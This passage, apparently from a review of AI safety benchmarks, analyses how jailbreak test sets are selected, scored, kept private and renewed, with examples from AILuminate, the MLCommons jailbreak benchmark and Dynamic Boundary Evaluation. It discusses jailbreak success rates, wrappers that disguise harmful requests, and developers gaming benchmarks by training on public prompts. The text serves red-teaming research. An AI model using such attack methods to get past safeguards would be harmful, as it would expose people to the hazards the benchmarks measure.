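$$\mathrm{Ver}(B)=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\frac{|G_m|}{|G|},\qquad \mathrm{Cov}(B)=\frac{|G_B|}{|G|}$$

*G*ₘ is the set of goals for which at least one prompt succeeds against model *m*, and *G*_B is the set of goals with at least one prompt in the benchmark.

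Suppose a benchmark for four goals has three prompts for the first goal, two for the second, one for the third and none for the fourth. Its coverage is 75%. One model complies with all five prompts for the first two goals, and another complies with a single prompt for the first goal. Their ASRs are 83% and 17%, so effectiveness, the average of the two, is 50%. The first model fails on half of the goals and the second on a quarter, so versatility, also an average, is 37.5%.

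### How the selection rules compare

Ranking by success selects the 500 prompts that break the most development models. The best-per-goal rule cycles through the goals, taking the strongest remaining prompt for each, until it has 500. A combined rule takes the best prompt for each of the 200 goals, then fills the other 300 places with the most successful remaining prompts, regardless of goal.

| Source of prompts | Effectiveness | Separability | Versatility | Coverage |
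|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain HarmBench goals | 18.4% | 75.6% | 18.4% | 100% |
| WildJailbreak | 63.2% | 86.7% | 63.2% | 100% |
| Random choice from the pool | 53.1% | 86.7% | 66.7% | 95% |
| Ranking by success | 81.8% | 71.1% | 66.9% | 77.5% |
| Best per goal | 73.3% | 84.4% | 85.4% | 100% |
| Combined rule | 80.3% | 75.6% | 81.0% | 100% |

Disguising the goals raised effectiveness from 18.4% to 53.1%. Choosing the prompts that succeeded against the most development models added another 29 percentage points, nearly as much as the disguise had.

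Ranking by success leaves out 45 of the 200 goals, which explains nearly all of its lower versatility. Its prompts succeeded on 66.9% of all goals. That is 86% of the goals it included, about the same rate as the best-per-goal rule. The development models probably guard best against the missing goals, so a tester who ranks by success may learn least about the harms that are hardest to elicit.

Very effective prompts also tend to separate models less well. The best-per-goal rule separated 38 of the 45 pairs among the ten models in this comparison, while ranking by success separated 32. When most prompts break most models, the scores bunch near the top, much as they bunch near zero on a saturated benchmark. The pattern didn't hold for a second benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built from multi-turn attacks. There the combined rule had both the highest effectiveness and the highest separability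 (80.0%), and the best-per-goal rule had the lowest separability (62.2%).

Separability is a strict measure, because two models' intervals can overlap even when the difference between the models is statistically significant. With 500 independent prompts and ASRs near 50%, the intervals stop overlapping at a difference of about 9 points, but a difference of about 6 points is already significant in an ordinary test.

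As in Rainbow Teaming's archives, the high ASR results from selection, so it isn't an estimate of how often a typical jailbreak works. In the single-turn benchmark, the best-per-goal rule looks better for comparing models, though it lowers effectiveness by 8.5 points.

### New prompts from public ingredients

Zhang and colleagues tested renewal by building a new edition with none of the first edition's prompts and ranking the ten models again. Only four of the 45 model pairs changed order between editions (Kendall's tau = 0.822). They also removed the Llama models, and then Gemma, from the development set. The ASR of related models fell by 0.2 to 1.6 points, so there was little sign that the benchmark is unfair to relatives of the models used to build it.

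A new edition of a benchmark can preserve the ranking of models while changing their scores. If every model's ASR rose by ten points in the new edition, the ranking would be the same, but a developer who compared this year's score with last year's would wrongly conclude that safety had declined.

A more serious limitation is that the goals and attack methods are public. A developer can run the same four methods on the same 200 goals, train a model to refuse the resulting prompts, and then do well on every later edition made this way without having seen it, because the new prompts would come from the same distribution as the training data. Samvelyan and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama 2 resisted held-out prompts of that kind almost perfectly, yet a new search still often succeeded against it. A thorough renewal would also change the goals, attack methods and development models. The procedure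 allows this, and effectiveness rose as Zhang and colleagues added models and methods, but someone has to supply the new goals, methods and models.

It's also unclear how well prompts chosen on four small models work against strong defences. Zhang and colleagues write that every evaluation model had an ASR above 60%, including OpenAI's o1, yet they also report 7.0% for Llama3-8B-RR, a version of Llama 3 hardened against jailbreaks. The benchmark has no harmless requests, so it can't be used to measure whether a model refuses too much.

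### AILuminate's matched sets

MLCommons keeps part of AILuminate, its safety benchmark for chatbots, secret. *AILuminate* (Mattson, Liang and Vanschoren, 2025) introduced version 1.0, which McGregor and colleagues describe as an effort by more than 100 researchers and engineers to fix the failures found in an earlier version. Suppliers produced more than twice as many prompts as the test needed, and MLCommons split them into a public practice set and a hidden official set (MLCommons, *Robust Assessment Standard*). According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, each set has 12,000 prompts per language, with no overlap, and a system should score about the same on either.

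This gives MLCommons a private set matched to a public one from the start, whereas GSM1k was built years after the public test it matches. If a system does clearly better on the public practice set, its developer has probably trained or tuned it on those prompts. With 12,000 independent prompts in each set and an unsafe-response rate of 2%, even a difference of about 0.35 percentage points would be statistically significant.

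Comparing practice and official scores can reveal overfitting only if the same judge scores both sets. MLCommons' *Technical Users* lists an offline practice test, which uses an open classifier such as Llama Guard, and an online one, which uses the same private judge as the official test. The online test is therefore the better choice for detecting overfitting. But MLCommons lets developers publish only official results under its name, so readers will rarely see both scores.

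MLCommons grades systems relative to a reference system. A system earns "Good" if it gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many unsafe responses as the reference, "Very Good" below that range, "Fair" above it and "Poor" at three times or more. Only "Excellent" has an absolute threshold, an unsafe-response rate of 0.1%. Relative grades keep the scale useful as models improve, but the same grade can mean different things in different years. A system with an unsafe-response rate of 3% would be "Good" if the reference's rate was 4%, but "Poor" if a later edition used a reference with a rate of 1%. MLCommons ties every official score to a release version for reasons like this.

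### The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

AILuminate's prompts are mostly direct or only moderately deceptive. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) test whether systems still behave the same way when known jailbreaks are applied to such prompts. They ran AILuminate's practice prompts on 12 systems and kept the prompts that drew an unsafe response from at least two systems. From these, they took the 75 prompts for each of 11 hazards that the most systems had handled safely. Two reviewers then chose 24 prompts per hazard, for a total of 264 seed prompts.

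The team then disguised the seeds with 12 published attacks and sent both the plain and the disguised versions to eight open-weight systems. They scored only 11 of the attacks because the judge couldn't reliably assess responses to the other one. Their main measure is the resilience gap:

$$\mathrm{RG}=\mathrm{NVR}_{\text{baseline}}-\mathrm{NVR}_{\text{attack}}$$

NVR is the non-violating response rate, the share of responses that don't break AILuminate's rules. A positive gap means the system became less safe under attack. Across all systems, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, so the average gap was 7.57 percentage points. The table shows some of the hazards.

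| Hazard | Unsafe, plain prompts | Unsafe, jailbreaks | Resilience gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

The hazards that systems handled best in plain form had the largest gaps, so a low unsafe-response rate on plain requests was a poor predictor of behaviour under attack. However, the plain rates are imprecise because each comes from 192 responses (24 seeds across eight systems). The 1.56% rate for violent crimes represents three unsafe responses.

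The average gap also differed sharply by system size. The three smaller systems had a mean gap of about 21 points. If the overall average gives each system equal weight, the five larger ones must have averaged slightly below zero. The larger systems' individual gaps varied, but the overall deterioration came from the smaller ones. One of the smaller systems, Qwen 2.5 7B, was at a disadvantage because Maple and colleagues had also used it to generate one attack and to choose attack settings. They noticed this after running the test and calculated that dropping the affected attack wouldn't change Qwen's grade.

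Maple and colleagues keep the exact attacks secret, but they made them by applying already published jailbreaks to public practice prompts. Developers can't train on the test prompts directly, but they can apply published jailbreaks to the same practice prompts. A good score is therefore evidence of resistance to known types of attack, but little evidence of resistance to new ones. In version 1.1, the team plans to take the seed prompts from the private official set instead.

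### Systems that did better under attack

Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative resilience gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses to the jailbreaks than to the plain prompts. Maple and colleagues suggest that a system may have failed to decode a disguised request, that the judge may have failed to interpret a disguised answer, or that the system may have refused because it recognised the jailbreak's form.

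Failure to decode seems the least likely explanation for these three, since they are among the larger systems tested and smaller ones should have more trouble with encoded text. They could plausibly have recognized the form, since a suspicious wrapper could make a system refuse a request it would otherwise answer. There was room for improvement because the screening had selected prompts that some systems answer unsafely in plain form. Chance may also contribute, since the 95% margin of error is nearly 4 points for a system with an unsafe-response rate of 11% on 264 independent plain prompts.

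A tester could distinguish these explanations by putting harmless requests in the same wrappers. A system that refuses them is reacting to the wrapper. If it answers them correctly, it can decode the format, and its refusals of harmful requests are more likely to be based on the requests' content. People should also read a sample of the encoded responses that the judge marked as safe.

Refusing anything that looks like a known jailbreak may do little harm to legitimate users, as Maple and colleagues note, so it isn't necessarily a flaw. But it resembles the dataset shortcuts in guardrail classifiers, and it may fail as soon as an attacker finds an unfamiliar wrapper.

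The judge's errors make all the gaps harder to interpret. On responses labelled by people, it missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. These rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole, because the judge would then flag 37.9% of even a perfectly safe system's responses, twice the measured average. The labelled responses were presumably harder to judge than typical ones, many of which are probably plain refusals.

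The judge's true error rates on the benchmark are therefore unknown, and they may differ between plain prompts and jailbreaks. Suppose a system's true unsafe-response rate is 5% in both conditions, and the judge catches 83.6% of unsafe responses in both. If the judge also flags 7% of safe responses to plain prompts and 14% of safe responses to jailbreaks, the measured unsafe-response rates will be 10.8% and 17.5%. The resilience gap would be 6.7 points even though the system was equally safe in both conditions. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that judge errors may not cancel out, and plan a new judge and more human labels for the next version.

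### Testing near each model's limit

A fixed set can be too easy for one model and too hard for another. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, propose Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, which gives different models different prompts but places their scores on one scale. It uses the Rasch model from educational testing, in which the chance of passing depends only on the model's ability θ and the prompt's difficulty β:

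$$P(\text{pass})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

A model passes a harmful request by resisting it. A model with an ability of 1 passes a prompt of difficulty 1 half the time, one of difficulty 3 about 12% of the time and one of difficulty −2 about 95% of the time. A response provides the most information about the model's ability, θ, when the chance of passing, *p*, is near 50%. The information is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), so one response at 50% provides about as much as 25 responses at 99%.

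Wang and colleagues built the scale by having nine open-weight reference models answer each candidate prompt 40 times. They kept a prompt if at least one model passed it between 20% and 80% of the time, which left 293 prompts for harmful requests. To place a new model on the scale, they hold the difficulties of these anchor prompts fixed and repeatedly give the model whichever prompt is most informative given the current estimate of its ability.

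If the new model falls outside the range of the nine reference models, a search algorithm combines harmful requests with 397 published jailbreak techniques to find prompts near the model's limit. It gives each prompt the reward

$$r=1-2\,|\hat p-0.5|$$

where *p̂* is the observed pass rate. A prompt that the model passes half the time earns 1, one that it passes 20% of the time earns 0.4, and one that it always fails earns nothing. An ordinary attack generator would prefer the last of these. The reference models then answer the new prompts, which puts the prompts on the existing scale.

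When Wang and colleagues removed one reference model at a time, the order of difficulty hardly changed, and the removed model's estimated ability moved by at most 0.034 units. New models were harder to place on the scale. Three of the five they tried were above the range for harmful requests, which ended at 1.05. After the search had added new prompts, they estimated phi-4's ability at 2.26 using all the anchors and 2.80 using only the adaptively chosen ones. The reported standard errors, 0.026 and 0.048, are far too small to explain that difference. The two estimates predict pass rates of 44% and 57% on a prompt of difficulty 2.5.

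Part of the problem may be that the reference models are too weak to measure very hard prompts. A prompt at the limit of Falcon-H1R-7B, the most resistant new model, has a difficulty of about 3.3. The strongest reference model should pass it about 10% of the time, and the weakest less than 2.5% of the time. Adding a stronger reference model would help.

A single scale may also fit jailbreaks poorly, because one number can't show that one model resists role play but not ciphers while another does the reverse. For one reference model, the search found prompts near its limit, but the Rasch model predicted an average pass rate of 83% on them. The method also starts from published techniques, so it can find the right difficulty for each model without finding a new kind of attack.

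Benchmarks can also avoid a fixed prompt set by measuring the attacker's effort. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares four leading models by the estimated cost of reliably jailbreaking each one into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Cost is easy to understand, but it falls as attack tools improve, so a lower figure next year wouldn't necessarily mean that a model's safeguards had weakened.

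### What secrecy costs

A private set is harder to train on, but outsiders can't check it. The audits that found AdvBench's near-duplicates were possible only because anyone could download the prompts. If AILuminate's official set had similar faults, its users would have to rely on MLCommons to find them. A developer with a poor official grade can't review the failed prompts either, so it can't tell whether its system gave a harmful answer or the judge made a mistake.

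Publishing a matched practice set is a partial solution, because faults in one half of a randomly divided pool are likely to occur in the other. Giving auditors controlled access is another. Maple and colleagues keep the full record of prompts, responses and human labels for authorised reviewers, and a member organisation has already reviewed the attack code. A reviewer with no ties to MLCommons or the developers would be more convincing. For example, one of the paper's co-authors works at Google DeepMind, and two of the eight systems are Google's, though this doesn't suggest that anyone favoured Google's systems.

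The team also withholds each system's results for individual hazards, partly because it can't yet calculate margins of error that include the judge's mistakes. The reason is sensible, but a buyer who cares about one hazard gets only an average over all systems.

A public body could hold the private set instead. NIST's *FAQs* describe a programme that tests models on blind data in a closed environment. This reduces the conflict of interest, but it covers only the models that developers volunteer.

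### Leaks through testing

A private test set can leak through its scores. As the work on adaptive reuse showed, the risk grows with the amount of information each test returns. AILuminate gives an overall grade and 12 hazard grades, each with five possible values. A report of only these grades carries at most about 30 bits, equivalent to 30 yes-or-no answers, while a log of every result would carry up to 12,000 bits.

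Selecting the best result from repeated tests also distorts scores more on a small benchmark. If a developer tests 20 equally good variants with independent errors and keeps the best, a true unsafe-response rate of 2% would look like about 1.8% on 12,000 prompts, while a true rate of 11% would look like about 7.4% on 264 prompts. A small private benchmark therefore needs a stricter limit on submissions, even if no prompt ever leaks.

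The prompts themselves are more exposed. Testing a system through its developer's servers means sending the prompts there, and a single run reveals the whole set. MLCommons asks people not to record or share the prompts. Maple and colleagues tested only open-weight systems, partly because they could then control what happened to the prompts. Their results therefore don't cover the leading closed models.

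Testing a closed model without the risk that its developer keeps the prompts requires an agreement that it won't, or a test environment that neither side can copy from. A simpler precaution is to treat prompts as public once they have passed through a developer's servers and use new ones for the next official test, which means that private benchmarks also need renewal.

### Linking one edition to the next

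Each new edition of a benchmark makes old scores harder to compare with new ones. The resilience gap for text systems was 19.8 points in version 0.5 of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark and 7.57 in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn against reading this as progress, because the systems, seeds, attacks and judge had all changed. For the version 0.5 baseline, MLCommons used 1,200 prompts from a public demonstration set. *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* didn't name the systems tested, so outsiders can't rerun the same ones on the new version to measure how the difficulty changed.

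The most direct way to link the two editions is to run the same unchanged systems on both. Suppose three open-weight reference systems have ASRs of 10%, 20% and 40% on the old edition and 18%, 33% and 57% on the new one. The odds of a successful attack have roughly doubled for each system. A new system with an ASR of 14% on the new edition would therefore have scored about 7.5% on the old one. It is safer than an older system that scored 10% on the old edition, even though its raw score of 14% is higher.

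Keeping some old prompts in the new edition is another way to link the two editions, and it helps when the older systems are no longer available. If the new edition keeps 100 old prompts and adds 400 new ones, a tester can compare old and new systems on the shared 100 and use those results to estimate how hard the new prompts are. However, with only 100 independent prompts and an ASR of 10%, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points.

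The shared prompts are also the ones most likely to have leaked. Suppose a new system would have an ASR of 10% on the old prompts and 18% on the new ones, but its developer trained it on the old prompts, which lowered the first figure to 2%. A tester who estimates difficulty from this system's responses will conclude that the new prompts multiply the odds of success by 11, when the correct factor is about 2. Adjusting for the wrong factor would convert the system's 18% on the new prompts to 2% on the old scale instead of 10%, so the leak would make the system look safer even on prompts its developer had never seen.

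Dynamic Boundary Evaluation avoids part of this problem because its reference models don't change, so they can't learn the anchor prompts that editions share. A tester can measure the new prompts' difficulty on such models and then score the new system on the new prompts alone. The anchor prompts are still useful as a check. A system that does much better on them than its score on the new prompts predicts has probably trained on them. It also helps to keep the anchor prompts private and to drop any whose difficulty has changed relative to the others.

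Reference models eventually become too weak, because they fail almost every prompt that challenges a new system. Builders therefore have to add stronger ones while the old ones still give useful results, and each link between old and new models adds some error. Four links with independent standard errors of 0.1 in log-odds would have a combined standard error of 0.2. An ASR of 10% converted back over four editions would have a 95% range of about 7% to 14%, before counting any error in the original measurement.

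If a new edition of a benchmark adds a kind of attack that the old edition didn't contain, such as long conversations or injections through software tools, no correction can produce an old score for it, even if the same judge scored both editions. The benchmark's builders should report results for the new attacks separately and start a new series for them.
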